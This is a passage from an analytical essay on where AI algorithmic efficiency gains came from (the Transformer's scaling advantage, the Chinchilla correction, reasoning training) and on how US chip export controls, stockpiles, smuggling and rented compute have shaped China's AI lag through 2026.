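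The February 2026 essay reaches a similar view from a different case. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matched it on reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. The essay divides that factor into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from fitting the software to the chips and 8x from better data. These are one outsider's guesses, but if they are roughly right, learning algorithms improved only about 1.3x a year, the rate Cotra assumed. She was still wrong about the total because she did not count all the ways to get more out of compute.

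### Where the 22,000-fold gain came from

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain with experiments on small models, replacing one modern component at a time. They tested the functions that neurons apply, the way a model keeps track of word order, the rescaling of signals between layers and the procedure for adjusting the model during training. Most of these improvements gave less than a twofold gain. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, gave the 7.9-fold gain described earlier. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, raises the total to about 76-fold, which is still about 290 times smaller than 22,000.

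They suspected that the missing gain appeared only in larger models, so they compared how the LSTM and the Transformer improve with scale. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size, so it has to squeeze everything it has read into that memory. A Transformer keeps all the earlier tokens available and calculates which of them matter for predicting the next one. Gundlach's team trained both at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million adjustable values, and fitted a curve to the best results:

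loss − 1.9 = constant × compute^(−*a*)

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is not perfectly predictable. The exponent *a* was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows that the compute a Transformer needs to match an LSTM grows as the LSTM's compute to the power 0.067 / 0.093, or 0.72. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's therefore grows as the LSTM's compute to the power 0.28, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

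In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9x at an easy target to 29x at a harder one. Extending the curves gives 77x at the compute typical of notable models in 2017 and 352x at the 2023 figure of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. An early-style Transformer, without the refinements added after 2017, had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one. Those refinements therefore give about the same modest gain at any scale.

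The second gain that grows with scale came from correcting a mistake. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make models larger, and less of it to train them on more text. In 2022 researchers at Google's DeepMind showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that model size and the amount of training text should grow together. By the formula in Gundlach's paper, this correction is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and about 7 at 10^23 FLOP.

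The reconstructed total for 2023 is 352 × 3.7 × 2.6, or roughly 3,360x, where the 2.6 covers everything that doesn't depend on scale. Because the factors multiply, the team compared their logarithms. On that measure, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the gain and the Chinchilla correction for 16%, together 88%. The reconstructed total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000x. Over the same eleven years, the two totals imply gains of 2.1x and 2.5x a year, which is quite close given how different the methods were.

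This makes the rate of algorithmic progress depend on the algorithm used as the baseline. If a developer adopts the mixture-of-experts Transformer and then only adds compute, its algorithms seem to improve by 63% a year when measured against the LSTM. Measured against an ordinary Transformer, they stay 2x better and show no yearly improvement.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate the LSTM curve across about five orders of magnitude of compute, from experiments that took three days on eight older Nvidia chips to the models of 2023. The curves fit closely where there is data, but a small error in the exponent grows the further the curve is extrapolated. Making the gap between the exponents 25% larger or smaller, while keeping the measured result at 10^16 FLOP fixed, puts the total gain between 485x and 35,860x. The paper also gives a range of 17x to 2.16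 million x, which exaggerates the uncertainty because it lets the curves move even where the experiments constrain them. The two scale-dependent changes supply most of the gain in every case.

Nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale as carefully as Transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap. The Chinchilla paper, which used different text and a different tokenizer, reported an exponent of 0.154 for Transformers, well above Gundlach's 0.093. Earlier studies also reached different conclusions about whether a network's design affects the exponent. One on speech recognition found, as Gundlach's did, that Transformers gain more from scale than LSTMs.

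The 88% may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that Gundlach's team treated mixture-of-experts as a constant 2x gain. One other study put the gain at 7x at 10^22 FLOP and another put it at 20x at 10^20 FLOP, and both found that it grows with compute. But filtering the training data may help less as compute grows, so the direction of the result seems more reliable than the number. The result also covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and only the period up to 2023.

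### What a developer short of compute would lose

Suppose a rival uses the same methods as the leader but has a tenth of the compute, while both increase their compute 5x a year and measured algorithmic efficiency rises 3x a year. If the algorithmic gains don't depend on scale, effective compute grows 15x a year and the rival is about 10 months behind by the threshold formula. If the entire 3x comes from running existing methods at larger scale, the rival must increase its own compute tenfold to catch up to the leader's current level, which takes about 17 months. The true delay should lie between the two, because better data and some better methods help at any scale. Multiplying the two growth rates would therefore understate it.

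Using an earlier version of Gundlach's figures, Forethought estimates that if developers had stopped scaling training runs at 10^18 FLOP, algorithmic efficiency relative to the LSTM would have risen 155-fold between 2017 and 2025 instead of 21,400-fold. It would have doubled every 13 months instead of every seven. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain would have come from the original switch to the Transformer. A limit on the size of training runs would therefore hold back capabilities for longer than the 3x figure suggests.

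Forethought also cautions that larger training runs may reveal kinds of improvement that don't show up at today's scale, so the past rate of progress at fixed compute might overestimate or underestimate the future rate.

### How much compute the inventors used

Developing a new method also takes compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute of every model the inventors trained for their paper and noted how many chips they had.

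Many of the 36 innovations took little compute to develop. The Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on eight Nvidia P100 chips, which together had about 1% of the speed of eight H100s. A single H100 at full speed would do the same work in 11 hours. Nine of the innovations used almost no compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and could be checked without training a model. Some of these nine still needed many chips for a short time. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading a model across machines, used hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

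Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible with limited compute. About half could still have been developed with no more than eight H100s, and about half with no more total compute than was used to train GPT-2. He concluded that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which have far more hardware than these limits would allow.

Barnett lists several reasons why his totals may be too low. Published papers leave out failed experiments, and often the later work of checking that a method still helps in a large model. This omitted work could be large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Barnett also had to leave out innovations that companies keep secret. On the other hand, researchers may have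 needed less compute than they used, since with fewer chips they could have run them for longer or designed experiments that used less compute.

The compute needed to develop new methods is also rising. Excluding innovations that needed almost none, the total used per innovation has grown about 2.5x a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware used will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. A cap on compute that would have had little effect in 2018 might then have much more, though these amounts are still 10 to 100 times smaller than those for the largest training runs of 2025.

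### Inventing a method and profiting from it

Gundlach's team warns that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress, which seems to contradict Barnett. Much of the conflict arises because Barnett weights all 36 innovations equally and looks at how much compute it took to invent them, whereas Gundlach's team weights each change by its effect and looks at how much compute a developer needs to benefit from it.

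The Transformer fits both accounts. A laboratory with eight H100s could easily have invented it, but the new design would have been only about seven times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^16 FLOP, compared with hundreds of times at 10^22 FLOP. Chinchilla corrected a mistake in earlier scaling advice, but finding it took a series of very large training runs. A developer without the compute for those runs would have lost little by following the earlier advice.

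A compute limit could still prevent some discoveries. A method that does worse than its rivals in small models but better in large ones would look like a failure to researchers who could test only small models. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described the opposite problem, in which changes that look good at small scale don't help at large scale. A careful team can get some warning from the slope of the scaling curve, as Gundlach's did with eight chips, but that team already knew that Transformers had become the dominant architecture.

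Both papers describe a period in which compute was growing quickly, and researchers might have behaved differently without that growth. The extreme case in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, where better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them, comes down to one formula, with *A* for algorithmic efficiency and *T* for training compute:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

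Once *A* overtakes *T*, capability stays at *T*² until the developer gets more compute, however good the algorithms become.

The paper's rival explanation is that researchers found methods that benefit from scale because they expected to have the compute for it. This implies that a lasting shortage would push them towards methods that make better use of small training runs. University laboratories already look for such methods to some extent, and Barnett makes the same point about his own results. If this is right, a developer permanently short of compute would lose less than the history of the Transformer suggests.

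This is plausible, but it is hard to know how many such methods exist. University researchers have had small budgets all along, and their results have been available to everyone, yet the largest gain that Gundlach's team measured came from a design that favours scale. An attempt to measure whether more researchers can make up for less experimental compute was inconclusive. DeepSeek's efficiency gains under export controls are the closest thing to a real test.

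### The reasoning models of 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led the model to correct answers.

The idea of trading training compute for compute spent at the time of use was familiar. Chess and Go programs had always played better when they had more time to search, and Epoch AI published a report on the trade in July 2023. But forecasters could not tell from this when developers would make the trade work for language models in general, or how well. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in early September 2024 by extending the trend in their measure of the frontier would have been slightly too low over the following year. Every model that raised the measure after that date was a reasoning model.

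The same data show that progress sped up in about April 2024, when models' yearly gains roughly doubled from 0.35 to 0.69 units. Reasoning models can't have caused the first months of this acceleration, because o1 came out months later. The acceleration may also be a false alarm, since the method used to detect it found one in 38% of simulations that had none.

Progress also sped up on a second measure, the time horizon. The research group METR defines an AI's time horizon as the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. According to *METR Time Horizons*, time horizons now grow about 10x a year, up from about 3x before 2024.

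Early reasoning models gained about as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. With effective compute growing 15x a year, that equals about ten months of progress. The gain was an algorithmic surprise for anyone whose forecasting model left it out, but it was small compared with the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts looked for. It also required more compute for every answer, because the models reasoned for longer.

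Developers have published very little about how much compute the new training used. The amount was probably small at first, since Barnett reported in 2025 that the stages after basic training generally used much less compute than basic training. That would help explain the speed of progress, because a company can increase a small part of its compute many times over in a year. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share, the compute used for it can grow only as fast as the company's total compute. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow for this reason in 2026 or 2027.

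Reasoning training also seems to need a capable model to start from. Reinforcement learning has nothing to strengthen if the model never solves a problem, and Forethought notes several studies in which small models stopped improving much earlier than large ones. Epoch AI thinks reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model the size of GPT-2. So the extra compute may have been modest, but only developers who could already train or obtain a large model could use the method. Forethought thinks the gain from reasoning training likely depends on scale, though nobody has measured it at different scales as Gundlach's team did for the Transformer.

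Some evidence suggests that progress depends less on scale. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and it thinks better data is an easier explanation than scale-dependent methods. Until developers publish what they spend on reinforcement learning, outsiders can't tell how much of that improvement a company with a fixed supply of chips could have achieved.

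## Chinese AI under chip export controls, 2019 to 2026

The American controls on AI chips are meant to limit the compute that any Chinese company can use to develop AI, whereas the computer controls of the 1990s targeted weapons programmes. The main rules date from October 2022, so there are four years of results to compare with what supporters and critics expected.

### The controls from 2019 to 2025

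The first major restriction applied to a machine for making chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government did not renew ASML's licence to ship one to SMIC, China's leading chip maker. ASML has never delivered one to China. McGuire (2025), in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, judges that SMIC still can't make chips more advanced than the 7-nanometre generation, which Nvidia last used for its A100 chip of 2020.

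In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of AI chips at least as capable as the A100, along with many of the tools for making advanced chips. The table lists the main steps up to the end of 2025.

| Date | Change | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Dutch licence for ASML's extreme ultraviolet machine lapses | SMIC has to use older machines |
| 2020 | US stops foreign factories that use American tools from making Huawei's chips | Huawei loses access to TSMC |
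| October 2022 | US bans the A100, better chips and many chipmaking tools | Nvidia designs the A800 and H800 for China |
| 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands restrict more tools; US bans the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designs the much slower H20 |
| December 2024 | US bans high-bandwidth memory and more tools | Huawei runs short of memory |
| January to May 2025 | Biden administration issues a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule; Trump administration declines to enforce it | Earlier rules stay in force |
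| April to August 2025 | US restricts the H20, then allows sales in return for 15% of the revenue | Beijing discourages companies from buying it |
| December 2025 | Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power | Nvidia seeks licences for Chinese customers |

The 2022 rule covered only chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia's H800 did arithmetic as fast as the banned H100 but exchanged data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. Chinese companies could legally buy it until autumn 2023, and DeepSeek used it to train its best-known models.

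### The H200 and Beijing's own limits

In January 2026 the United States began reviewing, case by case, applications to export Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The chips pass through the United States on their way from TSMC's factories in Taiwan so that the US government can collect a 25% tariff. That month, according to eyeonchina's *Where Are They Now*, Beijing instructed agents to block H200 imports and told companies not to buy the chips unless necessary. On 22 April Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China.

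In August Beijing licensed the first deliveries of H200 chips, which went to ByteDance and Tencent. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, and about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the previous quarter and had stopped shipping them. She gave no reason for the halt.

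Dividing $2.4 billion by 600,000 chips gives only $4,000 each, far below any plausible price, so Nvidia can't have booked most of the stored chips as sales in that quarter.

McGuire calculates that three million H200s would equal about 9% of the computing power Nvidia produces in 2026, so the 600,000 in Hong Kong equal about 1.8%. In his most generous case, Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia that year. Beijing was therefore choosing to hold back nearly half a year of Huawei's output, which caused at least part of China's compute shortage in 2026.

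This also counts against one of McGuire's forecasts. In December 2025 he wrote that Beijing's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. When Washington offered much better chips, Beijing refused most of them too. It wants companies to rely less on American technology, even if that does serious harm in the short term.

### Rented computers and the position in December 2026

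Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent American chips in overseas data centres, although they could not own them there. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, restricted such rentals with a rule that took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) says it intended the rule to align the limits on remote access with those on shipping chips.

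Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of compute to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is roughly the number of trillions of operations it does each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H200 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second and scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H200s. It applies to each data centre or linked group, so a company might stay under it by renting from several unlinked data centres.

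Data centres that already exceed the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk of smuggling. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

As of December 2026, Nvidia's best chips remain off limits to China, the H200 can be sold there with a licence but is no longer shipping, and renting the largest clusters requires permission. Congress may tighten the controls further. The House has passed a bill to put remote access under the export control law, and ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes Senate proposals to track chips after sale and to let Congress review licences.

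### What each side expected

Supporters of the controls expected China's chip shortage to grow, and the American lead with it. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that compute will probably decide the race because scale matters more and more in AI. McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms and electricity, which would leave compute as the only large American advantage.

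Opponents of the controls expected China to respond by making its own chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2023 that Chinese companies would build what they couldn't buy. Peter Wennink, who then ran ASML, predicted the same year that China would eventually develop its own lithography machines. Both companies stood to lose Chinese customers. In April 2026 Huang was still arguing that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

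Few of these forecasts gave a date or an amount, and almost any outcome short of Chinese parity or collapse fits most claims about the chip controls. That makes them harder to check than Groves's twenty-year forecast for the Soviet bomb, which was very wrong but specific.

### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

McGuire's estimate of Chinese chip production is an exception because it gives numbers for three years. He compared the chips' published specifications and multiplied them by the number of chips each company might make.

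| Year | Huawei chips, median case | Huawei chips, aggressive case | Nvidia chips | Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, aggressive case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | 5% |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | 10.1 million | 2% |

The last column assumes that Huawei makes twice as many chips as the high end of public estimates, though it is sometimes quoted as the central estimate. In McGuire's median case, the share is under 3% and falls to 1% by 2027.

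In the table, Huawei's chip output rises fivefold and Nvidia's only 2.25-fold, yet Huawei's share of compute falls by more than half. This requires Nvidia's average chip to improve roughly five times as much as Huawei's in two years. The forecast therefore depends more on whether both companies' published plans hold than on how many chips Huawei's factories make. McGuire expected the best American chip to be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by late 2027, up from five times in 2025. Under Huawei's own plan, its 2026 chips would do less arithmetic than its best 2025 chip.

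The comparison leaves out other Chinese chip makers, which understates China's share, and it leaves out Google's own AI chips, which overstates it.

Memory has limited Huawei more than processors have. The research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted by McGuire, estimates that Huawei could have made up to 1.5 million processor dies in 2025, enough for 750,000 of its two-die Ascend 910C chips, but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because it lacked high-bandwidth memory. The United States did not ban exports of this memory to China until December 2024, so one of the most effective controls came more than two years after the first.

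Three and a half years after Huang's warning, Chinese companies now build their own AI chips, and James says they have cornered the home market. But the chips are scarce and slower than Nvidia's. Feith notes that the newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still trails Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Huang was right that Nvidia would lose the market, and supporters of the controls have so far been right that Huawei could not replace what Nvidia had supplied. Wennink's forecast is still unresolved. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a prototype machine in Shenzhen could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips.

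### Stockpiles and smuggling

Chinese companies have also used many chips that the controls either allowed or failed to stop. They bought A100s before October 2022, H800s before autumn 2023 and H20s after that.

The largest known leak in the export controls was through TSMC. McGuire reports that in 2023 and 2024 TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies that ended up with Huawei, in breach of American rules. These are enough for about 1.5 million 910C chips, more than the 900,000 he assumes in his median case for 2025 and 2026 combined. He thinks most or even all of Huawei's recent chips may contain these dies. If so, Huawei's sales are poor evidence of what Chinese factories can make, and its supply could worsen when the dies run out.

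Estimates of smuggling are much rougher. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Nvidia made a little over two million that year, so the median is about 6% of its output.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, runs data centres in Southeast Asia for Chinese customers. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. They opened an investigation in 2024, but Nvidia kept selling to the company until June 2025. Because the company also rented out computers legally, investigators had to work out where each chip was and who was using it.

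### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, had bought about 10,000 A100s before the 2022 ban. DeepSeek released the language model V3 in December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January, as investors concluded that good models might need far fewer chips than expected.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, according to its technical report. The final training run took 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. The famous $5.6 million cost comes from multiplying those chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It excludes earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek states, as well as salaries and the price of the chips. Since experiments can take up most of a developer's compute, the full cost of creating V3 was probably many times higher.

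The chip-hours themselves are believable. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what the H800s could have done in that time at their top 16-bit speed. That fraction is normal for a well-run cluster. A calculation from the number of tokens and the size of the model gives nearly the same total.

DeepSeek saved compute in several ways, some of them shaped by the chip it had to use.

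- V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion adjustable values, of which it uses only 37 billion for each token.
- Most of the arithmetic used 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halves the memory they need and roughly doubles the chip's speed.
- A method called multi-head latent attention stores a compressed record of earlier tokens, so the model needs less memory when it generates text.
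- Engineers programmed 20 of each H800's 132 processing units to manage traffic between chips, which made up for some of the speed that Nvidia had removed from the links.

The last of these is a direct response to the 2022 rule, much as India's engineers turned to many cheap processors after the United States refused to let them buy a Cray supercomputer. It also explains why limiting only the links between chips did little to stop DeepSeek, since the chips' arithmetic speed was unchanged and good programming could make up for much of the slower communication.

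DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, the method OpenAI had used for o1 four months earlier. R1 matched o1 on many mathematics and programming tests. In a paper in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek reported that this further training cost $294,000 on 512 H800s, excluding the cost of V3. It also disclosed that it had used A100s for preparatory work on smaller models.

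V3 was unusually efficient, but only slightly ahead of the trend. Its March 2025 version scored 137 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 at 130, and used about an eighth as much training compute by Epoch AI's estimates. Nine months of progress should cut the compute needed 2.3x if algorithms improve 3x a year, and 5.6x at Epoch AI's best guess of 10x a year. An eightfold saving beats both rates but is well within the range of published estimates. Investors were surprised partly because they compared the price of a single training run with the entire budgets of American companies.

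DeepSeek has said that a shortage of computing power holds it back. Liang said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money, and McGuire points out that it again described compute as its main constraint in its V3.2 paper in December 2025. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's 910C performed only 60% as well as an H100, and the *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that problems with training on Huawei's chips had delayed the company's next major model.

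A data centre just under the new limit on rented computers, with about 750 H200s, would take five months to repeat V3's final training run, instead of two. That would be a nuisance for a developer that wanted a 2024-level model, but frontier runs have since become much larger.

### The frontier lag

The most cited measure of China's position comes from Epoch AI, whose index combines scores from dozens of tests on a single scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on this scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The frontier lag is the time between an American model reaching a score and a Chinese model matching it. From 2023 until the start of 2026, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. Every frontier model in that period was American.

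A second measure gives the same gap. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in November 2025, scored 145. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out 12 days later and scored 154. The frontier had been rising by about 15 points a year, so the nine-point difference equals about seven months of progress.

The lag looks surprisingly short in Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The American figures in the table are less certain than the Chinese ones, and those for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

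| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | xAI (US) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated | DeepSeek (China) | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 137 |
| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba (China) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
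| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145 |

In both pairings, xAI used about 100 times as much compute as its Chinese rival and scored two points higher. But Grok 4 used far more compute than GPT-5, so the comparison overstates how efficient the Chinese models were. Alibaba and Moonshot still used only about a fifteenth as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-5. Their runs were hardly larger than DeepSeek's, but their models scored eight points higher, partly because the companies had added reasoning training.

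The American government's estimate is similar to Epoch AI's. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, examined DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) estimates that the model was about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. CAISI used 16 sets of tests to place 35 models on one scale, giving equal weight to each of five subjects. The tests DeepSeek chose implied a lag of only two months.

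The disagreement comes mostly from the choice of tests. V4 nearly matched OpenAI's newest model on widely used tests but did far worse on tests that CAISI built or that were not fully public.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
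| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Computer security challenges | 71% | 32% |

Developers may train, deliberately or not, on material resembling the public tests, so the private tests are probably a better guide. CAISI belongs to the same department as the office that runs the export controls, so it may have an interest in finding a gap. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions to check that it was running the model properly.

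### Kimi K3 and the second half of 2026

The gap appeared to close in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. On the combined index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and trailed only the two newest American models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional view that Chinese models lag by six to eight months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted that K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests Moonshot published, but beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

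Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between US and Chinese models at 6% in June, before K3 came out, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). A gap in test scores doesn't translate directly into a lag in time, however, because the last few points can take as long to gain as the previous thirty.

British and American government testers found a wider gap in computer security (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, and the best American models averaged 28.5. On 41 tasks built around flaws in a browser, the American models gained full control of the program 20 times on average, while K3 never did. The tests were preliminary and covered only one skill, and the testers did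 not estimate an overall lag. They turned off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

Epoch AI's newer figures compare closed models with open ones, which anyone can download and run. In May it found that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January. Many of the best open models are Chinese, but this is not a measure of the gap between the two countries. In the same data the average gap was eight points, which would be more than six months at the earlier pace of 15 points a year, so part of the apparent narrowing may come from the method of converting points into months.

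By late November the forecasts had shifted again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a possible lag of up to nine months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. This suggests that Moonshot, K3's developer, relied heavily on rented computers. Moonshot's forecast is also one of the few in the dispute that can be checked within a year or so.

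### Did the controls work?

Critics can argue that the controls have not achieved their purpose. After four years, Chinese companies are a few months behind, sometimes less, and they publish models that anyone can run and charge low prices. eyeonchina concludes that, at least at first sight, the controls have not opened a significant gap between the best models. V4 was cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven of CAISI's tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. The chip shortage may even have helped by pushing Chinese engineers towards efficient methods, though these would also have been useful with more chips.

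Supporters reply that the controls have had little time to work at full strength. The H800 was legal until late 2023, memory until late 2024 and large rented clusters until November 2026. Chips stay useful for several years, so a stockpile delays the effect of a ban, as the captured German ore did for the Soviet Union. But the compute behind the largest models keeps growing several-fold a year, so a fixed stock of chips falls further behind. McGuire argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that V4 shows both that the American lead is holding and that the controls are working.

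This argument explains the remaining lag well, but it risks being impossible to disprove, because its supporters can attribute a growing lag to the controls and a shrinking one to loopholes. Their best evidence is more specific. Chinese developers themselves name compute as their main constraint, their training runs stayed near 4 × 10^24 FLOP through 2025, and Moonshot expects to slow down if it loses access to overseas chips. Still, the observed lag is shorter than the 10 to 17 months calculated earlier for a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute.

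One reason is that methods spread between countries more easily than chips. American researchers published the Transformer and the Chinchilla result, and Chinese companies can use both for free. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a report by a commission that advises Congress on China, describes Chinese AI as organised around open development and rapid deployment. A new technique from one Chinese laboratory is soon available to the others and to American companies. Open publication shortens the measured lag for a country short of chips, whether or not chip controls are in force.

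Chinese developers may also be distilling American models. The White House science office has accused foreign organisations, mainly Chinese, of doing this on a large scale. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and supports stricter controls, argues that they have kept up through distillation and loopholes in the chip rules. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) treats distillation as a response to the compute shortage, alongside smuggling and renting computers. DeepSeek told the reviewers of its *Nature* paper that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though V3 had learned from web pages that may contain text written by AI.

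Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, people and data from what they obtain from the United States. If most of their progress depends on copying, the lag would stop shrinking soon after the American companies stopped releasing better models. If most of it is their own, they would overtake the American companies.

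Limited capital is another possible cause of the gap. Kyle Chan, testifying to a House committee, said both the controls and limited capital hold Chinese laboratories back, especially start-ups. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Alibaba plans to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years, about $18 billion a year. That is less than a twentieth of what the largest American technology companies together spent on capital projects in 2025. McGuire thinks Chinese spending is low because companies can't buy enough chips. If he is right, the shortage of capital is mostly an effect of the controls. But American companies would probably have spent more anyway, since they have larger cloud businesses to pay for it.

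There is no direct evidence of what would have happened without the controls. Before they began, China accounted for 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue. If it still did, Chinese companies would be buying roughly five times as much computing power from Nvidia as Huawei would make in McGuire's aggressive case for 2026. They might then have matched the best American models, or a lack of experience and money might have kept them a few months behind. Chinese models already trailed American ones before October 2022, so the controls can't explain the whole lag.

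Next year's figures won't settle the question cleanly either, because the United States tightened its rules on rented computers at about the same time as American companies began cracking down on distillation. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, either or both changes could be responsible, and the lag alone won't be enough to separate their effects.

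## How far less compute would move AI timelines

Chip controls can change when the leading developer reaches a capability, when a rival reaches it, and the lag between the two. They mainly affect when the rival gets there, and therefore the lag.

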